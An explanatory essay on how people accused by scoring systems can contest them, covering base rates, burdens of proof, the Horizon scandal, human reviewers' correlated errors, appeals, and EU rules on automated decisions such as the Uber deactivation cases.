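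A classifier's score usually mixes individualised evidence with statistics about other people. Joan's score rose because her file shows no return flight and no payroll record. The missing return flight is individualised evidence, since people who still live in Britain normally come back and the record normally shows it. It happens to be misleading in her case, as a truthful witness can be. The missing payroll record is much more like the count at the rodeo. Joan would lack one wherever she lived, and it counts against her only because of what other people without payroll records have done. An essay detector's score is mixed in the same way. It responds to the text the student handed in, but a student who always writes plain, regular prose would have had much the same score without cheating.

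A reviewer could roughly separate the two parts by recalculating the score with the group traits set to typical values. If Joan's score falls below the threshold without her self-employment, the flag depended on it. The test is imperfect because other inputs may carry the same information. But this dispute doesn't decide most real cases. The gatecrasher puzzle is about evidence that meets the standard of proof and still seems inadequate, and a flag with 31% precision doesn't meet that standard.

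### Opening a review and overturning a decision

The accused person also has to meet a standard, which should depend on what they are asking for. Someone who requests a review is asking the organisation to spend some staff time. The review is worth doing if the chance that the decision is wrong, times the chance that the reviewer would notice, times the harm of leaving it wrong, is greater than the cost of the review. For example, if a review costs £100, reviewers catch half of all mistakes, and a wrongly stopped benefit costs a claimant £3,000, the office should review any decision with more than about a 7% chance of being wrong.

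Overturning the decision requires more, but not proof of innocence. If the office may stop a benefit only when guilt is more than 91% likely, it should restore the benefit once guilt is no longer that likely. Say that Joan's office made further enquiries and reached 95%. The table shows what three pieces of evidence would do, each taken alone, with invented figures for their strength:

| Joan's evidence | How many times likelier from an innocent claimant | Probability of guilt afterwards | What it should achieve |
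|---|---|---|---|
| A signed statement that she never flew | 1.5 | 93% | A review |
| Invoices for lessons in Leeds | 5 | 79% | Reversal |
| A note from the airline that she did not board | 20 | 49% | Reversal |

If the reviewer instead asks Joan to show that she is probably innocent, the invoices are not enough and the airline's note is barely enough. A reviewer who asks only whether the first decision was reasonable might also uphold it, even while thinking there was a 21% chance that Joan was innocent. Both reviewers would be applying a lower standard of proof than the office claims to use, without anyone having announced the change.

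If a signed statement is enough to get a review, everyone will sign one, including the guilty, and the statements will no longer help the office tell who is innocent. The office can then either review every contested case or ask for something harder to fake. Asking for more saves money, but it shuts out people who don't yet know what evidence the office has against them.

### Proving a negative and staying silent

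Huang and Grote point out that developers and authorities have to show that a model is reliable in general, while the person who contests a decision has to find the mistake in it. That division can be reasonable, but organisations can easily make it impossible for the person to find the mistake.

The accused may be asked to prove a negative. Joan cannot produce a record of a flight she didn't take. She can only offer facts that fit badly with living in Spain, such as her teaching in Leeds, and the office can always answer that she might have taught there on a visit. Australia's Robodebt scheme similarly left people to disprove debts that officials had calculated from averaged income.

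It makes more sense to ask each side for what it can most easily supply. The House of Lords took this approach in *Kerr v Department for Social Development* (2004), a dispute about a funeral payment. Lady Hale described benefit decisions as a cooperative investigation. The department knows what it needs to ask and uses the information it already holds, and the claimant answers its questions. In Joan's case, the office would first show her the departure record and tell her where it came from and how often such records are wrong. She would then say where she had been. The office could still find that she had moved only if the evidence as a whole persuaded it.

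Organisations also treat silence as guilt. Guilty people probably do ignore letters more often, so silence is some evidence, but it is easy to overrate. Suppose 60% of the guilty holders whom the company flags fail to reply, compared with 20% of the innocent ones, because they have moved house, are ill or took the letter for a scam. Silence then triples the odds of guilt and raises its probability from 31% to 58%. Even if every guilty holder stayed silent, the probability would be only 69%. At a ten-to-one ratio, the company therefore can't justify closing the account of everyone who doesn't answer unless almost all innocent holders reply. A rule about silence can also favour the accused. Some European bodies that settle disputes over removed posts rule for the user when the platform sends them nothing.

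### The presumption that computers work properly

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record in an English criminal case to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed dropping the requirement. Computer Weekly reports that the Post Office supported the change in its response to a 1995 consultation, calling the existing rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint". Since the repeal, courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

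The Post Office introduced its Horizon accounting system in 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often prosecuted the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran it. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) gives a reported total of more than 900 convictions for theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015. According to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, the Post Office didn't have to prove that Horizon was reliable, and subpostmasters who blamed the computer had no way to prove that it was at fault.

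Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, asked repeatedly for Horizon data before her 2010 trial but never got everything her expert wanted. The jury convicted her of theft and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, published on Bentham's Gaze, recounts that Mr Justice Fraser concluded in a 2019 civil case that software errors could have caused shortfalls in branch accounts. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction and 38 others. It found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall on an unreliable system as a real loss and leaving the accused to show that there had been none. In May 2024 Parliament quashed further convictions by statute.

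The presumption's role in causing this is less clear than campaigners suggest. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, published by Post Office Scandal, states that its writer knows of no subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption. The Post Office also withheld evidence of faults that it had a duty to disclose, and disclosure might have prevented many of the convictions under either rule. The old rule was not very demanding either. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working.

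But the presumption and the secrecy made each other worse, because a defendant needed evidence of a fault to displace the presumption, and the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held that evidence. The legal commentator Green (2023) argues in *Computer says guilty* that a presumption starts to cause miscarriages of justice when either the thing presumed or the chance of rebutting it is unrealistic. In the Horizon cases, defendants had no realistic chance of rebutting the presumption.

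A court that presumes the system is reliable because it nearly always works is also ignoring the base rate. Prosecutors choose their cases from the branches with shortfalls, not from all branches. Suppose that in a year 50 of 10,000 branches have a shortfall because of theft and another 50 because of a software fault. The software is correct for 99.5% of branches, but half of the subpostmasters with shortfalls are innocent.

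Members of the House of Lords tried twice in early 2026 to remove the presumption. The first amendment would have restored section 69. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), the justice minister, Baroness Levitt, accepted that it is extremely difficult for a defendant to prove a computer was not working, but objected that the change would also cover text messages and medical records. Parallel Parliament records that the second amendment would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Its supporters withdrew it on 10 March.

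In Parallel Parliament's *All 10 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 10th Mar 2026* (2026), Levitt makes a mostly practical case for keeping the presumption. Prosecutors rely on some kind of computer evidence in an estimated 90% of criminal cases. Without the presumption, a rape case that depends on social media messages might require a foreign company to certify its own systems, which British authorities cannot compel it to do. Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, replied that France, Germany and India all require more proof and their criminal courts still function. Levitt said the international comparisons needed more work.

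Her alternative is to invite the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes criminal court rules, to require safeguards and fuller disclosure where computer evidence could decide an issue. She said that once a defendant raises a real issue, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the computer was working. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron had asked how people could raise such an issue without proper access to the system. Fuller disclosure would help only if it came before the defendant had to identify a fault. The minutes of the committee's *Meeting on Friday 20th March, 2026* (2026) and *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026) contain no item on computer evidence. The presumption was still in force that summer.

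PROBabLE Futures, a research project led from Northumbria University, proposes that prosecutors and software developers carry the burden instead. It also proposes that prosecutors treat the known error rates of tools such as face recognition as evidence that helps the defence. This would address the problem Kidron raised, because a defendant could cite an error rate without having found the particular error.

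American judges have drafted a narrower rule, the proposed Rule 707, which Furman (2026) describes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. It covers AI output that a party offers without an expert witness, such as a face match presented by someone who only ran the software. The party would have to give notice and show, ordinarily by calling an expert, that the output came from reliable methods reliably applied to the facts of the case. The rule is limited to output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it, so it would probably not affect most text messages and medical records, which Levitt mainly worried the British amendments would cover. In May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend the rule yet and to keep working on the draft.

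## When a second reviewer adds information

In the million-account example, 9,950 of the company's 14,450 flags are on innocent people. The company could pay reviewers to check every flag before it closes any accounts. A reviewer who upholds some flags and dismisses others works like a second test, with its own hit rate and false positive rate, so we can use Bayes' rule to work out how much the review helps.

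### The reviewer as a second test

Let u_G be the share of guilty flagged holders whose flags the reviewer upholds, and u_I the share of innocent ones. For a flag that the reviewer upholds,

odds of guilt = (4,500 / 9,950) × (u_G / u_I)

Here is what three different reviewers would do to the company's flags:

| Reviewer | Upholds, of the guilty | Upholds, of the innocent | Guilty people still accused | Innocent people still accused | Precision |
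|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the machine | 90% | 10% | 4,050 | 995 | 80% |
| Shares many of its mistakes | 90% | 60% | 4,050 | 5,970 | 40% |
| Rubber stamp | 98% | 98% | 4,410 | 9,751 | 31% |

The independent reviewer clears 8,955 innocent people and 450 guilty ones, or about 20 innocent people for each guilty one. That is a large improvement, but it still isn't enough to justify closing accounts if wrongly closing one is ten times as bad as missing a fraud. By that standard, the reviewer must be 22 times as likely to uphold an accusation against a guilty account holder as against an innocent one, and this reviewer is only nine times as likely. To meet the standard, the reviewer would have to uphold no more than about 4% of accusations against innocent people while still upholding the same share of those against guilty people.

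A reviewer who shares the machine's mistakes clears the same 450 guilty people as one who doesn't, but fewer than half as many innocent ones. A reviewer who rubber-stamps the machine's findings dismisses 289 flags, 90 on guilty people and 199 on innocent ones. That is the same mix as among all the flags, so dismissing 289 at random would do as well. This review can even do harm if a tribunal later gives weight to the statement that "a caseworker confirmed the finding".

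As with a second flagging system, only innocent people whom the machine has already flagged count toward u_I. A reviewer who would clear 99% of ordinary customers might still uphold the accusations against 60% of these people, because they look guilty.

### Where shared mistakes come from

Joan's caseworker and the scoring model relied on the same false record of her departure. Looking her up again in the Home Office's travel data would feel like confirmation but add no information, because the record came from that data.

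Accurate data can also mislead two reviewers if they read the same incomplete file. Joan's file contains the office's payroll search but no invoices, because nobody asked her for any. Two caseworkers may interpret the file differently, but neither can consider evidence the office never collected.

A reviewer who sees the machine's score can repeat its mistake. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two forms of this bias. In *weak* automation bias, people follow the machine without consulting easily available contrary evidence. In *strong* automation bias, they know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway. An office could reduce the weak form by making caseworkers open every document before they decide, but that would do little for a caseworker who has read everything and still assumes the computer is more likely to be right.

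Another remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models write and test, lists this among its conditions for effective review. It is harder to arrange for accusations, because a caseworker in a fraud team knows that every file in the queue was flagged, even if the screen hides the score. The office would have to mix in unflagged files, as DWP does when it tests its model for benefit advances.

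Reviewers may also have the same incentives as the managers who set the threshold. If upholding a flag takes one click but dismissing it takes a page of reasons, or if the reviewer's record shows missed frauds but not wrong accusations, the reviewer will tend to make the mistakes those managers already preferred. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that review becomes rubber-stamping under pressure to get through cases, and argues that overriding the machine should not hurt the reviewer's career. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer can't, in practice, judge independently. Jovchevski and colleagues don't count mistakes as automation bias if an unreasonable workload caused them. That distinction seems right, and it matters for the remedy because a course on cognitive bias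 won't help a reviewer who has eight seconds per file.

### Why more reviewers may not help

If one reviewer isn't reliable enough, the company could use three and take a majority vote. The mathematical case for this is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If every member of an odd-numbered group has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

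With three reviewers as good as the independent one in the table, a majority would uphold 97.2% of the guilty cases and 2.8% of the innocent ones. Precision would rise to 94%, enough to meet the ten-to-one standard.

But suppose 8% of the innocent holders have files like Joan's, so misleading that any reasonable reader would uphold the flag. Each reviewer still upholds 10% of the innocent cases, because they also make a few independent mistakes on the other files. A majority vote removes nearly all of the independent mistakes but none of those caused by misleading files. Three reviewers would uphold 8.1% of the innocent cases, and a thousand would still uphold 8%, or 796 people.

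Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved that when all jurors see the same evidence, the chance of a correct majority verdict approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading as the jury grows. A large enough jury will work out what the evidence implies, but that may be false. If the standard of proof is higher than the evidence can support, no number of jurors can meet it.

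Keeping the reviewers apart doesn't solve this. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that people who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes because something else influences them all, such as a witness report, a shared method or a noisy room. The entry also describes a tension between Condorcet's two assumptions. The reviewers' mistakes look independent only among cases with the same evidence and circumstances, but in some of those groups the evidence misleads, so each reviewer is more likely to be wrong than right. Adding reviewers then makes the majority less likely to be right. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of getting a case like Joan's right, a majority of three has a 22% chance and a majority of nine has about a 10% chance.

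Statisticians have a rough way to express the loss. If n reviewers' mistakes have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. With a correlation of 0.5, three reviewers count as one and a half, and no number of them can count as more than two.

An organisation that uses several AI models as cheap reviewers may get fewer independent judgements than it has models, even if the models come from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences, asking whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. By the formula above, the nine were worth 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their mistakes had been independent. Kohli took the majority view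 of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may be fair readings of an ambiguous sentence. But on a task with definite answers, the nine were still worth only two judges.

Stronger models don't solve the problem either. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses to a prompt. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their mistakes had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones doubled the panel's effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three strong models, at 91.5% against 93.3%, so the added independence did not make up for the weaker models' lower accuracy.

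None of these tasks involved fraud or cheating, so the correlation could be higher or lower in those cases. A company that uses one AI model to check another's accusations should measure the correlation before treating the models' agreement as proof.

### Agreement rates and planted cases

Managers can easily count how often a reviewer agrees with the machine. But the agreement rate mixes together the two numbers that matter:

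agreement rate = precision × u_G + (1 − precision) × u_I

Even a manager who knows the machine's precision can't calculate from a reviewer's agreement rate alone how often the reviewer upholds correct flags and how often wrong ones. The problem is worst when the machine is usually right. If 950 of 1,000 flags are correct, a careful reviewer who upholds 98% of the correct flags and 20% of the wrong ones upholds 941 in all. A lazy colleague who dismisses 59 files at random, without opening any, also upholds 941. Both agree with the machine 94.1% of the time, but the careful reviewer clears 40 of the 50 innocent people and the lazy one clears about three.

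The rate at which a reviewer upholds flags is more useful when the machine is often wrong. Someone who upholds 98% of the company's 14,450 flags must be upholding at least 97% of the innocent cases, because there are too few guilty ones to make up the total. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends comparing how often reviewers override the machine with how often the machine is wrong. That would identify a reviewer who never overrides a machine with known errors, but it would miss one who overrides the right number of flags but chooses the wrong ones.

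The paper also recommends *seeded* cases, which are test cases with known answers that managers slip into the ordinary queue. A small number of them is enough to measure u_G and u_I separately. If a reviewer upholds 5 of 50 seeded innocent cases, the true rate is probably between 4% and 21%. If the reviewer upholds 30, it is probably between 46% and 72%, whereas a reviewer who rubber-stamps accusations would uphold nearly all 50.

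The way managers build the cases determines what they measure. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes an audit of an AI overseer that checks restaurant recommendations. Each planted bad recommendation breaks exactly one of the user's requirements, and the overseer always has access to a customer review that reveals the problem, so missing information can't explain a missed error. This is a good way to test whether reviewers use the evidence they have.

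This test would not show whether caseworkers could have caught the error in Joan's case, because nothing in her file contradicts the false departure. A caseworker could score 100% on planted cases of the restaurant type and still uphold every flag like hers. To test for that mistake, the office would need to plant copies of old cases in which the file looked damning but later proved wrong, and have someone ready to answer as the claimant when the reviewer calls. Offices could collect such cases from successful appeals, but they would miss the kinds of error that nobody has ever proved.

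Planting cases takes work, since reviewers mustn't be able to recognise the fakes and nobody should lose a benefit because of one. If half the planted files are innocent and reviewers know it, they may become more sceptical than usual. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts a checklist, which can establish that a reviewer exists and has an override button, with studies of whether overseers notice and reverse wrong outputs. It acknowledges that such studies need substantial expertise. The checklist takes much less work, but the rubber stamp in the table could pass it.

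### Appeals as a filter

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argued that an organisation can sometimes correct mistakes more cheaply by allowing appeals than by improving the review of every case. People who lose a case often know whether the decision was wrong. If those with a good case appeal and the others don't, the tribunal hears only a fraction of cases, including those decided wrongly.

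The argument depends on what an appeal is worth to each person. Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (1996) puts the condition in one line. Write R_w for the expected return from appealing a wrong decision, R_r for the return from appealing a right one, and c for the cost of an appeal. Only the wrongly sanctioned will appeal if

R_w > c > R_r

If a benefit is worth £3,000 and a tribunal reverses 80% of wrong decisions and 20% of right ones, an appeal is worth £2,400 to an innocent claimant and £600 to a guilty one. If appealing costs £200 in time and trouble, both will appeal. Shavell's remedy is a fee. A £500 fee would raise the cost to £700, which only the innocent claimant would pay. If appealing instead costs £3,000 because the claimant needs a lawyer, neither will appeal, but with a £1,500 subsidy the innocent claimant would appeal and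 the guilty one still would not.

In practice, some guilty people appeal and some innocent people don't, but wrong sanctions can still be much more common among appeals than among sanctions overall. Imagine 100,000 sanctions, of which 10% are wrong. If one in five of the 10,000 innocent people appeals, and one in fifty of the 90,000 guilty people does, there are 2,000 appeals from innocent people and 1,800 from guilty ones. A perfect reviewer would reverse 53% of the appeals, but the 8,000 wrong sanctions that no one appealed would stand.

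The filter has worked in one sense, because 53% of the appealed sanctions are wrong, compared with 10% of all sanctions. It also saves money. If each review costs £100, having the independent reviewer from the earlier table hear the 3,800 appeals costs £380,000 and corrects 1,800 mistakes, at about £210 each. Reviewing all 100,000 sanctions would correct 9,000 mistakes at about £1,100 each, and would also clear 9,000 guilty people, compared with 180 on appeal.

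That strongly supports having appeals, but gives little reason to rely on them alone. Reviewing the 96,200 sanctions that nobody appealed would correct another 7,200 mistakes for about £1,300 each, less than the £3,000 that each mistake costs its victim. It would also let 8,820 more guilty people go, so whether it is worth doing depends on how bad that is. Getting more innocent people to appeal avoids most of that trade-off. If 40% of them appealed instead of 20%, the same reviewer would correct another 1,800 mistakes. If the rate stayed at 20%, a perfect reviewer would correct only 200 more than the current one.

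### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

A newspaper that learned of the 53% reversal rate might report that more than half of the sanctions were wrong. The organisation might answer that it has had to reverse only 2% of them. The true figure in the example is 10%, and neither number reveals it. The reversal rate depends on who appeals and how well the reviewer works, as well as on how many sanctions were wrong:

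| Sanctions that are wrong | Innocent people who appeal | Guilty people who appeal | Reviewer | Reversal rate | Wrong sanctions left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 2% | Perfect | 53% | 8,000 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.5% | Perfect | 53% | 9,500 |
| 10% | 20% | 20% | Perfect | 10% | 8,000 |
| 1% | 20% | 2% | Perfect | 9% | 800 |
| 10% | 20% | 2% | Reverses 5% at random | 5% | 9,900 |

An organisation could lower its reversal rate by making fewer mistakes, by encouraging hopeless appeals or by telling its reviewers to reverse less often. Without further information, readers of published reversal rates, such as those from social media companies, can't tell these causes apart.

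The organisation does not know the share of wrong decisions among people who did not appeal. In the main example this is 8,000 out of 96,200, or 8.3%. If the organisation picked 500 of those cases at random and investigated them properly, it would find about 42 mistakes and could estimate the rate at between roughly 6% and 11%. Adding the successful appeals would then give a fair estimate of the total number of wrong decisions.

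### When the filter fails

Shavell's condition fails when the innocent person doesn't know that the decision is wrong. Joan knows she never flew, but a claimant who receives a debt notice based on a complicated calculation may not know whether it is right, and may assume that the office calculated it correctly. Shavell's 1995 article discusses such imperfect information, as well as differences between litigants.

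Those differences matter most for the fee. A £500 fee separates the guilty from the innocent only if everyone can afford it. Joan's office has just stopped her payments, so she may be unable to pay for an appeal worth £2,400 to her, while a guilty claimant with savings could pay and hope to win. The time an appeal takes, illness and poor English deter appeals much as a fee does, but nobody has set them at a level meant to deter the guilty. Small sanctions cause a different problem, because few people will spend an evening contesting the removal of one post, even if they are sure it broke no rule.

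The filter also works only if the reviewer can tell innocent claimants from guilty ones. With the reviewer who shares the machine's mistakes, an innocent claimant has a 40% chance of winning and a guilty one 10%, so an appeal over £3,000 is worth £1,200 to the innocent claimant and £300 to the guilty one. The gap is narrower, but a fee between those amounts could still deter only the guilty. With the rubber-stamp reviewer, both have a 2% chance and an appeal is worth £60 to either, so no fee or subsidy can separate them. Few appeals might then mean that innocent people have correctly judged appealing to be pointless.

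Guilty people may also appeal because appeals by innocent people make any appeal look credible. The economist Edward Schwartz criticised Shavell for assuming that appeal judges ignore the fact that somebody has appealed. If only wrongly sanctioned people appealed, a rational judge should reverse every decision, and then guilty people would appeal too. Shavell replied that judges don't reason this way, and that colleagues who teach civil procedure thought it unseemly for a judge to cite the appeal itself as a reason to reverse.

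Cameron and Kornhauser (2005), in *Decision Rules in a Judicial Hierarchy*, allow judges to draw the inference and set out when the filter survives. In their model, an appeal either reveals the truth, with probability π, or reveals nothing, in which case the judge reverses. A guilty person therefore wins with probability 1 − π. If d is the amount at stake, the guilty stay away only when (1 − π) × d is less than c, which means

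π > 1 − c/d

If the benefit is worth £3,000 and an appeal costs £200, the tribunal would have to uncover the truth in more than 93% of cases to deter guilty people from appealing. Below that, some of them appeal, and judges can no longer treat an appeal as proof of innocence. Lowering the cost of an appeal lets more innocent people appeal, but the tribunal then has to be more accurate to deter the guilty.

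The same paper contains an argument for putting the burden on the accused. Cameron and Kornhauser find that if the first judge has no clear evidence and only one party is sure to know the truth, the judge should rule against that party, because that party will appeal only if the ruling is wrong. Joan is the one who knows where she lives, so her office could cite this result in its defence. But the result holds only if wrongly sanctioned people reliably appeal. If only one in five does, ruling against everyone in doubtful cases leaves four out of five innocent people with the sanction.

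Appeals may also change how carefully people make the first decision. In *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (2006), Shavell argued that the threat of an appeal improves decisions even if few people bring one, because adjudicators try to avoid appeals. Chopard, Fain and Roussey (2017) showed that a right of appeal can also reduce adjudicators' effort, so it doesn't always make decisions more accurate. A caseworker might, for example, approve a doubtful flag because they expect the tribunal to correct any mistake. The prospect of an appeal has no such effect on a scoring model. With a threshold of 0.70, it flags the same people however many of them win on appeal, unless reversals cause its managers enough trouble that they change the threshold.

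## What the law requires of notice and human review

The rubber-stamp reviewer in the million-account example upheld 98% of flags whether or not the person was guilty. Under European data protection law, a decision that such a reviewer confirms still counts as automated, and the accused person gets extra rights. British law applies a similar test. Under American constitutional law, whether a machine made the accusation matters less than whether the government gave the person notice and a fair chance to answer.

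### When a decision counts as automated in the EU

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Stopping a benefit qualifies, but removing a single post usually doesn't. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* lists three exceptions, which apply when a contract with the person makes the automated decision necessary, the law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

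Under EU guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by paying someone to click "confirm". *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), quotes these guidelines, which require oversight to be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Dutch draft turns this into questions an organisation can ask about its reviewers, namely whether they have more information than the algorithm, whether they can correct its data, and on what basis they may overrule it. In one of its examples, an address field is empty because the person's address is protected, but an algorithm might treat the gap as suspicious. The draft says reviewers may sometimes need to contact the person about an odd or missing entry. Joan's caseworker would have learned from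 such a phone call that Joan never took the flight.

In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company draws strongly on the score when it acts. A German bank had refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. If the Court had accepted this, neither company would have owed the applicant an explanation, since the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA had refused nobody. The same reasoning could apply to a firm that sells fraud scores to banks.

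The Court did not say how strongly a decision must depend on an automated score for the ruling to apply. In a letter to the Dutch parliament (Staten-Generaal), the Dutch government interprets the ruling as covering any decision that depends mainly on the score, even if a human takes the final step. Authorities can still use software to choose whom to investigate. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that this needs no specific legislation if officials have checked for discrimination beforehand and a human then meaningfully reviews each case.

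### The Uber drivers accused of fraud

Uber told four drivers that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud and that the decision was final. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the messages to three of them gave no details of the alleged fraud. The drivers went to court in Amsterdam, arguing that software had made the decisions and that nobody had given them a chance to respond.

Uber described a process with more human review than many benefit offices have. Software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud. Two members of Uber's risk team then examined the case, and internal protocols required them to look at facts beyond the software's signal. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling, adds that the two had to agree before Uber deactivated anyone. The first court accepted that humans had been sufficiently involved.

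The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, it found that Uber had not shown the work of its team in Kraków to be much more than a purely symbolic act. Uber gave no examples or figures of cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make it permanent. BDK Advokati report that Uber also failed to explain how its employees had influenced the three deactivations. The court therefore treated them as solely automated and found that Uber had breached Article 22.

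The fourth driver lost. The message to that driver had described the alleged behaviour, and nobody disputed that Uber had held a personal interview before the deactivation. The court thought this made real human intervention plausible enough.

Uber lost because it had the burden of proving that its reviewers did anything important, and the court found that it had not done so. The court did not find that the reviewers had ignored the files, or that the drivers were innocent. Putting the burden on Uber is sensible, because only Uber could have produced the reviewers' notes or a record of how often they cleared someone. Some later accounts blur the distinction between what Uber failed to prove and what the court found. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement from the drivers' union, says the court found that the review was nothing more than symbolic.

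An interview is a reasonable sign of real review because it can bring in evidence the software never had, which a second employee reading the same trip records cannot do. But a company could interview every driver and deactivate them all regardless of what they said. To rule that out, a court would need to know how often drivers changed the reviewer's mind, or how the reviewer handled planted cases with known answers.

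The court also ordered Uber to explain the automated decisions. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, the legal scholar Metikoš (2023) objects to the court limiting the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions, and notes that the Austrian regulator had granted one in a partly automated case. Under the Dutch reading, a company that adds meaningful human review no longer owes this explanation of the algorithm, even if the decision was based mostly on the algorithm's output.

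The drivers did not get their explanation quickly after they won. According to ADCU, Uber gave them more information about its human review but nothing meaningful about the profiling. In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber had failed to comply in two drivers' cases and owed €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day it did not comply.

In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 over other deactivations between 2018 and 2022. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, reports that no human was involved when Uber temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or deactivated them for low ratings. According to the news report *Dutch regulator fines Uber*, the company replied that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. Uber has appealed. If the fine stands,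 organisations will find it hard to argue that Article 22 doesn't apply to a suspension because it is only a preliminary step. Suspended drivers, like Joan, lose their income from the first day.

### What the accused person must be told

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. The Court of Justice explained this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to know which of her personal data the credit agency had used and how. A complex formula would not be enough, because she couldn't understand it. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

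That last suggestion is a counterfactual explanation and has the weaknesses that Freiesleben and colleagues identified. The Court also ruled that a company that wants to withhold a trade secret must show it to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the secret against the person's rights. An accuser can't declare its fraud rules confidential and refuse to answer, as Uber had tried to do.

Social media users have more detailed rights under the Digital Services Act. Article 17 requires a platform that removes a post or suspends an account to give reasons, including the facts it relied on, the rule it applied and whether it used automated means to find the post or decide the case. Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise complaint handling, and the platform may not decide complaints by automated means alone.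 The Act does not ban fully automated first decisions, so a person may not get involved until the user appeals. The smallest platforms are exempt from Article 20.

A user who still disagrees can go to an independent dispute body under Article 21. The body charges the user little or nothing and normally decides within 90 days. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable costs. A user who loses doesn't have to pay the platform's costs unless they acted in clear bad faith. This is close to the subsidy Shavell proposed, but guilty users can use it too. The ruling doesn't bind the platform, so its value depends on whether platforms comply.

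The EU's AI Act covers decisions in which a human plays a real part. If an organisation uses a *high-risk* system in a decision that seriously affects someone, Article 86 lets that person ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include those that judge eligibility for public benefits and those that watch for cheating during tests. This right would partly fill the gap Metikoš describes. But the Act's high-risk category for credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so a bank customer accused of fraud may have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

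The accused person must ask for all of these rights except the statement of reasons. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* cites a Dutch survey in which almost 40% of people did not know they could ask for a human to step in.

### Pending changes to the EU rules

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. According to PPC Land, the text would also state that a company may rely on automation alone even if a human could have made the decision. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objects that the proposal abandons a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a compromise text under discussion among member states in the Council appears to have removed the change. The existing Article 22 still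 applied when the regulator fined Uber.

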